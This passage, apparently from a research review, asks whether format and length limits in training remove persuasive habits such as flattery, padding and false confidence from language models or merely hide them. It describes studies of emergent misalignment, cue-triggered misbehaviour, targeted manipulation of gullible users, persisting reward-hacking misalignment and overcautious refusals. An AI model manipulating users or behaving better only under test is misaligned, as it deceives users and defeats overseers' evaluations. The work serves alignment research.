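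On three other benchmarks, changing the format shifted the models' reasoning styles by up to 1.5 standard deviations, while changing the subject from mathematics to general knowledge in the same format shifted them by less than 0.2. A format limit can therefore shape free-form answers on subjects that the training did not cover.

It is less clear how much of the gap in "wait" reflects a change of habit. Lee and colleagues counted the word per answer, and longer answers have room for more of any word. In the length-penalty experiment, the rate of "wait" per token fell during the mathematics training, but on the hinted questions it was about the same with and without the penalty. Comparing two trained copies also can't show whether multiple choice reduced the self-checking or open questions increased it. It also isn't obvious which copy a reader should trust more. An answer without interruptions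 is easier to follow, but "wait" sometimes marks real doubt, and leaving it out can make an uncertain answer look certain.

Training in a narrow format can also make free-form writing less appealing. *Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,500 factual questions. Each prompt listed the correct answer among 15 wrong ones, and the model had to write out its choice inside a fixed template. A model judge then compared its creative writing and role-play with GPT-4's. Its win rate fell from 74.2% before the training to 63.0%, whereas training on mathematics alone left the rate unchanged. The drop may mean only that the judge found the stories duller, not that the model had become less inclined to persuade. Stories also give little room for the unearned confidence that matters in advice.

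Li and colleagues also measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Training on mathematics or code lowered entropy in every domain they tested, including creative writing, while training on creative writing raised it in every domain. The change depended mainly on the kind of training task, and overlap in subject made little difference. Low entropy makes a model's wording predictable, but the model doesn't necessarily express more certainty, since it could predictably say that it doesn't know.

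### Skill and style

The same training on factual questions raised the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 41.5% to 51.3%. Its averages in mathematics and programming changed by less than a point. However, the judge rated its writing as worse than before. A developer who sees either accuracy or style carry over from a narrow format therefore can't assume that the other did too.

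Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-DRIFT*, studied only skill. They collected 958 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had failed in all 64 attempts. GRPO learns nothing from such problems because every answer in the group scores zero, so the researchers rewrote these in easier formats, with four options, ten options or part of the answer filled in. In every format the model still had to write out the answer, not just a letter. They fine-tuned a model on its own correct solutions to the rewritten problems, then tested it on the original, open versions. More skill carried over when the training format was closer to open writing. The model solved 11.1% of the originals after training with four options, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with partly filled answers.

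The model had trained on these same problems, with the same answers, so some of the gain may come from memorization. On new problems, training on a single format helped little. Qwen's accuracy on a set of hard competition problems was 15.67% before training, 14.82% after training with four options and 16.15% after training with partly filled answers. Training on both formats together raised it to 18.36%. The larger number of examples in the mixture can't fully explain this gain, because combining the four-option versions with the open originals lowered accuracy to 12.39%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to variety, which would make sense if training on a problem in several formats makes a model rely less on the quirks of any one of them.

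### When a habit of full answers resists a limit

Habits from ordinary answers also carry over into limited ones. Assistants often add framing, caveats or reassurance even when the user wants only a sentence or a label. Han (2026) studied why in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* by fine-tuning three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 240 requests in Chinese. One copy learned from proportionate answers, another from full answers that avoided saying too little, and the third from minimal ones. Han then gave all three the same 50 new requests, each with an instruction to keep the answer within bounds. The table gives the average length of their answers in Chinese characters.

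| Instruction | Trained on proportionate answers | Trained on full answers | Trained on minimal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative without rambling | 23.4 | 33.8 | 28.7 |
| Cover only the current request | 22.2 | 40.4 | 27.3 |
| Add no help that the user did not ask for | 24.1 | 28.6 | 27.0 |

The copy trained on full answers wrote the most under every instruction, although its lead over the proportionate copy in the last row could be chance. It wrote too much partly because it failed to stop. When Han supplied an opening that was already a sufficient answer, this copy ended there in 48 of 100 cases, compared with 62 for the proportionate copy. In a 7B version of the experiment, the gap was much wider, at 3 cases compared with 49. The excess also came partly from including too much content. Asking the model to cut material worked better than asking it to compress its answer, which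 often left the answer long.

The full answers in the training data were longer than the others, so the model may have learned to write at length more than to help. Further training that favoured minimal answers also reversed the habit. The average length under the second instruction fell from 40.4 to 13.0 characters, and answers to requests with no limit averaged 12.0. Han measured these later figures on only 12 requests for each condition.

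This kind of leakage can help a developer who imposes a limit through the prompt. Graders can mark down flattery or reassurance that remains in short answers, and the correction may carry over to longer ones. They can't correct a habit that the instruction suppresses completely.

### What the pattern predicts for persuasive habits

If persuasive habits carry over to other formats as length and format habits did, padding and opening praise should be the easiest to reduce, because they are mostly extra words. A length penalty on ordinary questions should make them rarer in free-form answers to similar questions. The effect would probably be weaker when someone asks for a speech or a product comparison, and a request for more detail could undo some of it.

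Choosing the side that a grader favours differs because it is closer to a skill, and a model can learn it from multiple choice without writing any prose. In the heat-pump example, it might learn to pick the option that says the homeowner will save money. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that what a model learns about a question in one format can partly carry over to open writing, at least for questions like those in training. If so, the free-form answer would start from the same unsupported conclusion, and the model could argue for it with the fluency it had before training.

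Unearned confidence is harder to predict. The curt refusals suggest that explanations are among the first things models cut when pushed to be brief, and an answer without explanations can sound more certain than it should. But the length-penalized models also became more open about relying on hints, and the judge's ratings showed no increase in confident falsehoods.

All of these predictions are inferences, and the main reason to doubt them is that the reward may differ. Most of the experiments rewarded answers that a program could check, and Han's main comparison trained models to imitate written examples. In Clark and colleagues' task, an optional "that" affected the reward only by adding a token. A compliment to a human grader also adds tokens, but it may win approval, which can offset the length penalty. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

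## Whether the limit moves persuasion into another habit

Training with a format limit can suppress one persuasive habit and strengthen another that the reward model also rewards. The most direct evidence comes from *Reward Bias Substitution*, where a length penalty shortened a small model's answers but also made the model more overconfident and less accurate.

### How the pressure moves

Suppose a reward model gives credit for length, confidence and correctness. When the starting model answers questions like the homeowner's, its longer answers tend to be less confident, because qualifications take up room, and they are slightly more often correct. The developer then cancels the credit for length but leaves the credit for confidence unchanged. Training no longer favours long answers, so the qualifications they contained become rarer and the average answer becomes more confident.

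The researchers behind *Reward Bias Substitution* work this out exactly for a simplified case in which the features follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy moves the average of feature j by

(1/β) · Σₖ cₖ · ρⱼₖ

where cₖ is the weight that the reward gives to feature k, and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between features j and k in the starting model's answers. All features are in standard deviations. As an example, let β and all three weights equal 1. Length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with correctness, and confidence and correctness are uncorrelated.

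| Weight on length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | Shift in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original reward) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0 (length credit cancelled) | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −1 (length penalized) | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The researchers describe the effect as optimization pressure moving from one feature to another. In this calculation, though, the pressure towards confidence is the same in every row. The correction instead removes the credit for length, which had been holding confidence down.

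The result depends on whether length and confidence are positively or negatively correlated in the starting model's answers. If its longer answers were more confident, perhaps because it padded them with sales talk, the same penalty would reduce confidence. A developer therefore can't predict a limit's side effects from the reward model alone.

### What reward models favour besides length

Reward models and other automated judges have long favoured answers for how they look. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that contained a feature such as bold type, removed only that feature, and had judges compare the two versions. A judge with no preference would pick the original about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo, then a common judge on public benchmarks, picked it 89.5% of the time for bold type and 75.75% for lists. It also favoured exclamation marks (80.5%)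 and an affirmative tone (88.75%), neither of which needs markup. A model trained without markup could therefore still raise its score through wording.

The effect of lists on human preferences is harder to isolate. In about 50,000 votes by chatbot users, 38.8% of the preferred answers contained lists, compared with 31.7% of the rejected ones. But the preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160, and they may have been better.

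Zhang and colleagues also found a case where correcting some biases made another worse. Other researchers had retrained a reward model on data designed to remove several biases, but not format biases. The table shows how often each version of the model preferred an answer with a given feature to the same answer without it, based on 200 pairs per feature.

| Feature | Before the correction | After the correction |
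|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Emojis | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

The preference for bold type weakened and the preference for lists grew. A mild preference for an affirmative tone became a stronger dislike of it. A small amount of data can also introduce such biases. When Zhang and colleagues added comparisons favouring lists to an otherwise filtered training set, equal to 0.7% of its size, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

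These judges are now old, but newer reward models have biases too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. On a set of school mathematics problems, it compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words. An older model scored the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did so less often, and the padding sometimes led them to score the wrong answer higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

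Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left others as plain statements. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it carried the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Length can't be the whole explanation. The hedge adds a few words, which could lower the score from reward models that penalize length, but the older model favoured length and still scored the plain version higher.

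A length limit and a reward model of this kind both discourage qualifications. Qualifications take up limited space, and the reward model already scores qualified statements lower than flat ones.

### A length penalty and overconfidence

To see whether this happens in training, the researchers behind *Reward Bias Substitution* added a length penalty to a fairly standard RLHF setup. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on chat requests from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and scored the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. From each score they subtracted

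λ · (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At the highest setting, an extra 100 tokens cost 8 points. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 600 steps, with four sampled answers per prompt and a KL penalty of β = 0.02. The researchers updated only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory.

They then gave the models 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked the answers. They also used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. To measure sycophancy, the researchers questioned the models' answers and counted how often the models abandoned correct ones.

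The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals for the unpenalized and most heavily penalized models.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
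| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence gives no information about correctness.

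With the penalty at λ = 8, the model gave shorter answers, was wrong more often and was slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. RLHF without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty appears to be the cause. The changes at λ = 4 were in the same direction, but most were small enough to be due to chance. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady throughout, so a developer who tested only in that format would have missed the problem.

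Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and few readers would treat "84% sure" differently from "80% sure". The gap between confidence and accuracy matters more. It grew from 0.24 to 0.43, leaving stated confidence at 84% and accuracy at 41%. About four fifths of that growth came from the fall in accuracy. A well-calibrated model's confidence would have fallen as its accuracy did.

The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. The interval at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, but sampling 1,000 questions would produce an error of only about 0.03 either way, so most of the width must come from differences between the four runs. Feng and colleagues found similarly large differences between seeds when they measured how often models admit failure.

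Two details of the setup limit the comparison with free-form training. All the runs, including the unpenalized ones, cut answers off at 256 tokens, so the experiment compares a length cap with the same cap plus a penalty. Answers averaging 204 tokens were already close to that cap. The confidence test asked for a number in a set format, while the training requests called for ordinary prose, so the change appeared in a format the models hadn't trained on. Nobody measured how confident their prose sounded.

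The cause isn't settled either. The researchers did not check whether the change came from the reward model scoring confident answers higher. A length penalty doesn't directly favour a higher number, since "90%" is no shorter than "60%". Training may have taught the model to drop hedges in its chat answers, and this may have spread to the numbers it gives. The researchers also did not measure how often the models declined to answer the quiz questions, though they think refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

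### How far this bears on persuasion

The overconfidence matters for persuasion only if readers believe it. Graders are known to be lenient towards assertive answers, which suggests that readers might. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites work in which researchers varied how assertive answers were, and people missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. That finding concerns tone, whereas the penalized models stated a probability, and a reader might find a number easier to discount than a confident sentence. The length experiment had no human readers, so it shows that the model's confidence became less reliable but not whether anyone would have believed it more.

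The length experiment may also have missed stronger effects, because it did not count fabrications. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a separate audit of the same reward model, in which the auditors rewrote answers to add one attribute at a time while keeping their length the same. Of 17 attributes, the reward model favoured 10 that a stronger language model judged to be faults. These included made-up supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. Either would sway a reader more than four extra points of stated confidence, and a length penalty does little to discourage them. The auditors caution that a policy need not learn every bias of its reward model.

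Other results suggest that a length penalty doesn't always push models towards confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a re-test of Singhal and colleagues' penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The answers still got worse late in training, but the remaining fault was nearly the opposite of overconfidence, with the models refusing requests they should have met. The re-test gave examples of these refusals but did not compare their number with that of an unpenalized model, so it supports the general idea of a shift more than a shift in any particular direction.

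The length-penalty experiment on mathematics problems, described in the previous section, found no sign of overconfidence. A program checked the answers, so the reward gave no credit for sounding sure. This may explain why the result differs from that of the UltraFeedback experiment, where the score came from a reward model known to rate plain statements above hedged ones. The difference fits the idea that a penalty does most harm when the rest of the reward favours persuasion, although the two experiments also used different models and tests.

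It is hard to say whether larger models would behave the same way. The formula doesn't depend on a model's size, and even the best reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedging. But length, confidence and correctness may correlate differently in a larger model's answers, and these correlations determine the direction of the shift. A larger model might also express doubt in fewer words, which would make a length penalty less harmful. The drop in quiz accuracy could be partly due to a 3-billion-parameter model easily losing factual recall under further training.

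### Agreement takes fewer words

Flattery often takes many words, though an answer can agree with the user in only a few. To study how length and agreement are related, *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed an existing set of chatbot answers to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The analysis kept only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, which left 14,375 answers from eight models. A language model had labelled each answer by whether it endorsed what the poster had done.

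Endorsing answers were about 125 characters shorter on average (95% interval 109 to 140), after the researchers allowed for differences between models and between posts. The models' one-word verdicts on the same posts, given in a separate query, showed no reliable link with the length of the full answers and matched the endorsement label only 72% of the time. Endorsing answers may have been shorter because they didn't need to explain why someone was wrong.

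A length penalty could therefore favour agreement. At about four characters per token, 125 characters are roughly 30 tokens. With the penalty from the earlier worked example (0.001 points per token and β = 0.05), saving 30 tokens would multiply an answer's relative probability by 1.8. If a model initially sided with the author half the time, and the reward model scored both kinds of answer equally before the penalty, it would end up siding with the author about 65% of the time. The model can probably learn to disagree in fewer words, but this estimate assumes that it can't.

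Other evidence on the link between length and sycophancy is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which training five models to sound warmer made them affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more often, while their answers became shorter. It also cites a case in which a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either verbosity or sycophancy showed more of the other as well. If the second pattern is more common, a length limit would reduce both. The UltraFeedback experiment found no significant change in how often the model abandoned correct answers under pressure, but the model already did so most of the time before training, and the test doesn't measure compliments or siding with the user.

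For the homeowner, a length penalty might thus remove the praise for thinking ahead and keep the unsupported "yes, it will save you money".

### Why a fixed test set can miss the shift

Suppose a developer corrects a reward model for length, then trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one. *Reward Bias Substitution* sorts the possible outcomes by the change in true quality and by whether any surface feature other than length has changed. A surface feature here is one that shouldn't affect quality, such as unearned confidence.

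| Other surface features | Quality rises | Quality stays the same | Quality falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Successful mitigation | No effective change | Overcorrection |
| Changed | Contaminated success | Neutral bias substitution | Harmful bias substitution |

The UltraFeedback run at λ = 8 counts as harmful substitution because confidence rose and quiz accuracy fell. That label depends on using quiz accuracy to measure quality. The classes also don't distinguish increases from decreases, so a welcome drop in flattery would count the same as a rise. A developer concerned about persuasion therefore needs to look at the measurements behind the label. The scheme covers replaced habits but not hidden ones, because it assumes both policies answer the same kinds of prompts.

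Developers often evaluate a reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers, without training a policy. The researchers prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit set fixed and changes only the starting model. The example below adapts it to the earlier formula. It sets β and all weights to 1, assumes that confidence and correctness are uncorrelated, and uses a correction that cancels the credit for length.

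| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit answers are the same in every row, so any score based on them is the same too. The rows differ in how the features occur together in the answers that each starting model writes, and the audit set contains no information about that.

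The theorem shows that an audit score can't guarantee a good outcome, but such scores can still be useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard audit set had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of picking the best of several answers, and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. The theorem also has an exception. If the audit answers come from the starting model, a developer who knows β can reweight them by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

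The converse theorem is that measuring quality and the other surface features in answers from both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the classes. The theorem is still useful because it directs developers to the trained model's answers. The guarantee covers only the features they measure, and it uses averages, so it would miss a model that became much more confident on some questions and less confident on others. It also requires a measure of true quality, which is hardest to get when graders can't verify the answers.

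The researchers re-tested two published length corrections on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had used, and the results show how an audit can mislead in practice. The first correction, post-hoc calibration, fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. The second comes from Fein and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers. It finds and removes a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each corrected reward model chose the best.

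The calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when measured the usual way, across all chat prompts together. But a reward model in use compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On a set of mathematics problems it rose from 0.076 to 0.096. The four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers to the chat prompts and longer answers to the mathematics problems. The chosen chat answers became slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others, and one reward model's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

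Removing the internal direction did better, weakening the link between score and length within chat prompts for all five reward models. For four of the models, the answers chosen after the correction won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons with the uncorrected choices. For the fifth, they won 46.2%. The researchers did not measure confidence or flattery in any of the chosen answers, so the failures could just as easily come from overcorrecting for length as from another habit replacing it.

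That omission is common. In a survey of 30 published works on correcting reward biases, none reported enough to certify a successful mitigation. Twelve showed better quality in the trained model's answers but did not track a full set of other features. None of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence, so a length correction could have made models more overconfident without anyone noticing.

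## Telling a removed habit from a hidden one

A removed habit and a hidden one look the same in the format used in training. If the model no longer compliments the homeowner in its one-sentence answers, it may have become less inclined to flatter, or it may have learned only to leave compliments out of one-sentence answers. The evidence on which is more likely is mixed, and most of it comes from experiments on harmful behaviour in general.

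### Why narrow training might remove a habit

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. The effects of good training might spread in the same way, so a model that learned to be candid in one-sentence answers might become more candid in answers of any length.

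*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and from reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers. A reward contains far less information than a written example, so a broad change seems easy to set off.

Wang and colleagues then reversed the effect in GPT-4o. About 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1% on 44 test questions, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code. They suggest that good training in another domain mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading, while good training in the original domain does more to undo it. This is discouraging for format limits,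 because flattery and padding belong mostly to free-form prose, which format-limited training leaves out.

The best evidence for removal comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They wrote prompts on three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) for four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned copies of several open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each on bad answers for one combination of subject and task, such as medical advice. The bad behaviour spread readily to other subjects but less readily to other tasks. Good behaviour spread further, as fine-tuning on good answers for almost any one combination brought misaligned answers close to zero on a test covering 29 subjects and all four tasks, whichever combination had caused the bad behaviour.

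Retraining also worked when the misaligned model wrote its own answers and a well-behaved model scored each token. This method is closer to RLHF than imitating fixed examples is.

A one-sentence answer about heat pumps and a full page of advice about them share a subject and a task, which should make carry-over more likely. But Askin and colleagues did not vary the format of the answers, and Lee and colleagues found that format affected a model's reasoning style more than subject did.

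The models in these experiments had gone through extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them. Askin and colleagues suggest that good behaviour may have spread so easily because retraining restored this older default. A persuasive habit, however, may itself be the older default, learned from human text or from earlier training on approval. A format limit would then have to establish a new default.

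The case for removal also depends on whether persuasive habits share a source. Wang and colleagues think that models learn many characters from their training text, and that training on a narrow set of bad examples strengthens a character who would give such answers. If flattery, padding and false certainty all come from something like a salesman's character, discouraging one might weaken the others, but if they are separate, suppressing flattery may do nothing about false certainty.

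### How a habit can depend on a cue

Models can also learn to behave differently in different contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat answers. They asked the models eight questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. In one version of the test, they used the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) to tell the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

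| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Ordinary questions | Same questions with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have concluded that the harmless examples had solved the problem. The template contains no harmful request, yet the templated answers showed the same broad misbehaviour, extending beyond code, that Betley and colleagues had described. In that earlier work, models trained on lists of numbers had also misbehaved mainly when the test called for a format like the one in training.

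Training on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat answers encourages a tendency to misbehave that depends on code-like prompts. A general tendency to misbehave would help a model reproduce the insecure code but make the harmless answers less likely, while one that depends on code-like prompts fits both.

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of its recipes contained poison.

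Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 harmless chat answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the template was used. Betley and colleagues had measured a rate of 65% on prompts that resembled coding tasks, without the later harmless training, though their test was not identical.

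Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues stress that this is about ten times the rate without the template. The remaining misbehaviour seems real, since the original GPT-4o gave no such answers and the cases clustered in particular questions. Still, the later training removed nearly all the bad behaviour, even in a format that it did not use. Inoculation prompting, which Dubiński and colleagues also tested, left misbehaviour that certain prompts could bring back.

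### Cues that nobody planned

The researchers in these experiments deliberately included bad examples, but ordinary training data can tie behaviour to format by accident, because developers assemble it from many datasets, each with its own style. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd behaviours of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to such differences in style. Some of that data came from information-extraction tasks, with labels such as "Context:" in the prompts and answers such as "YES" or "No".

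Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 then used 70% fewer tokens on average, often replying with a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed. The extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training had worked much like a format limit. The model learned from them to be terse when a prompt looked a certain way, but it still wrote at length otherwise.

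Later reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily break such a link. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics problem sets, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the answers used a Python algebra package. Tülu 3 has no access to this package and can invent its output. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics problems made the model use the package 50% more often, and its accuracy fell. This behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics, where wrong answers should have reduced its reward. In other preliminary tests, reinforcement learning weakened some behaviours learned from examples and strengthened others.

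Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a habit that is itself persuasive. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the approval of simulated users who wanted advice about personal problems. In one version, only 2% of the users gave approval for harmful encouragement, and each conversation came with notes on the user's character. One user was a man who had shouted at his wife and staff. The model told him to assert his dominance when the notes described him as gullible, but suggested looking for the causes of his anger when they described him as independent.

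Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Williams and colleagues also let all users reward harmful encouragement and added safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. The harmful behaviour barely declined, but the test scores improved. They also found that harmful behaviours often spread from one kind of conversation to another, so persuasive habits can either carry over or stay confined to one kind.

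Their reward favoured a split in behaviour more strongly than a format limit would. Gullible users rewarded encouragement and the others did not, so a model could earn more by treating the two groups differently. A format limit applied to every training prompt does not create this difference between prompts.

A habit can become hidden without anyone intending to hide it, because training strengthens links between cues in the prompt and the answers that follow. Williams and colleagues compare the targeted manipulation to a backdoor, a secret trigger that an attacker plants in a model, though no attacker was involved here. A model that recognizes a test and behaves better during it could produce the same pattern for a different reason.

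### When the good behaviour is inside the format

Most of these experiments train a bad behaviour in a recognizable context and then look for it there. With a format limit, the developer instead trains good behaviour inside the format, and the old habit may survive outside it.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what the bad training data looked like is unlikely to guess the cue that brings the behaviour back. A developer who imposed a one-sentence limit can find a hidden habit more easily because they know the cue, and they can remove the limit by asking an ordinary question with no length instruction.

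The reversal also weakens the analogy with mixed data. If every training prompt includes the limit, flattering less in general earns the same reward as flattering less only in one-sentence answers. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which models learned broad misalignment by default and a narrow version was a distinct solution. If good behaviour follows the same pattern, training only on one-sentence answers could remove more flattery than the mixing experiments suggest. The one-sentence answers would still need to contain some flattery for graders to mark down.

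A developer can also recreate the contrast by accident. Suppose half the training prompts have a word limit, and graders penalize flattery when there is a limit but reward it when there isn't. The model can then score best by flattering only when there is no limit.

The closest match to a format limit is an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), described by Dubiński and colleagues. MacDiarmid's team took models that had learned to earn reward by cheating and had become more broadly misaligned, then applied RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests but persisted in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps and uses tools. On some of these tests, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also discusses RLHF failing to carry over from chat to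 agentic tasks, but cautions that the usual size of the gap is unknown. It adds that safety training on short interactions puts little pressure on behaviour in long ones.

Dubiński and colleagues used the same arrangement with GPT-4o, training it to behave well in chat after it had learned a habit tied to code-like prompts, but almost none of the habit remained. One possible reason for the difference is that the Python template changed only the form of an answer to the same question, whereas an agentic task changes what the model has to do. Free-form answers differ from capped ones mainly in form, which suggests that much of the effect of training on capped answers could carry over to free-form ones.

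How the models acquired the habit may matter too. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code by imitating examples, while the models of MacDiarmid and colleagues earned reward for cheating. Persuasive habits also earn reward when graders fall for them, so in this respect they look more like the second case, where up to 70% remained. No experiment has separated the two explanations, though.

Bad behaviour in a new setting may come from the setting itself rather than from a surviving habit. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less often for safety failures in the whole system and were more likely to ignore problems or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Working in a team gave them a reason for neglect that a single agent doesn't have. Similarly, asking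 for a full report may encourage padding in a model that had no particular tendency to pad.

Better models may not close the gap between single agents and teams. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend in the gap as models became more capable. Claude Mythos Preview, an advanced Anthropic model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

### Changing the format by degrees

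A developer can learn more by testing several intermediate formats than by comparing only capped and free-form answers. Dubiński and colleagues similarly tested prompts that resembled coding tasks to different degrees. Placing a question inside a code template usually produced the most misaligned answers from GPT-4o, while a note that the user was a Python programmer produced a smaller increase. Misbehaviour therefore depended partly on how closely the prompt resembled the training data.

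With a format limit, the steps would move away from the training format. The invented figures below show how often four models might compliment the user when answering the same questions. The three models on the right were trained with one-sentence answers.

| Instruction | Starting model | Habit removed | Partial carry-over | Habit hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
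| Answer in up to 100 words | 40% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| None | 60% | 6% | 45% | 60% |

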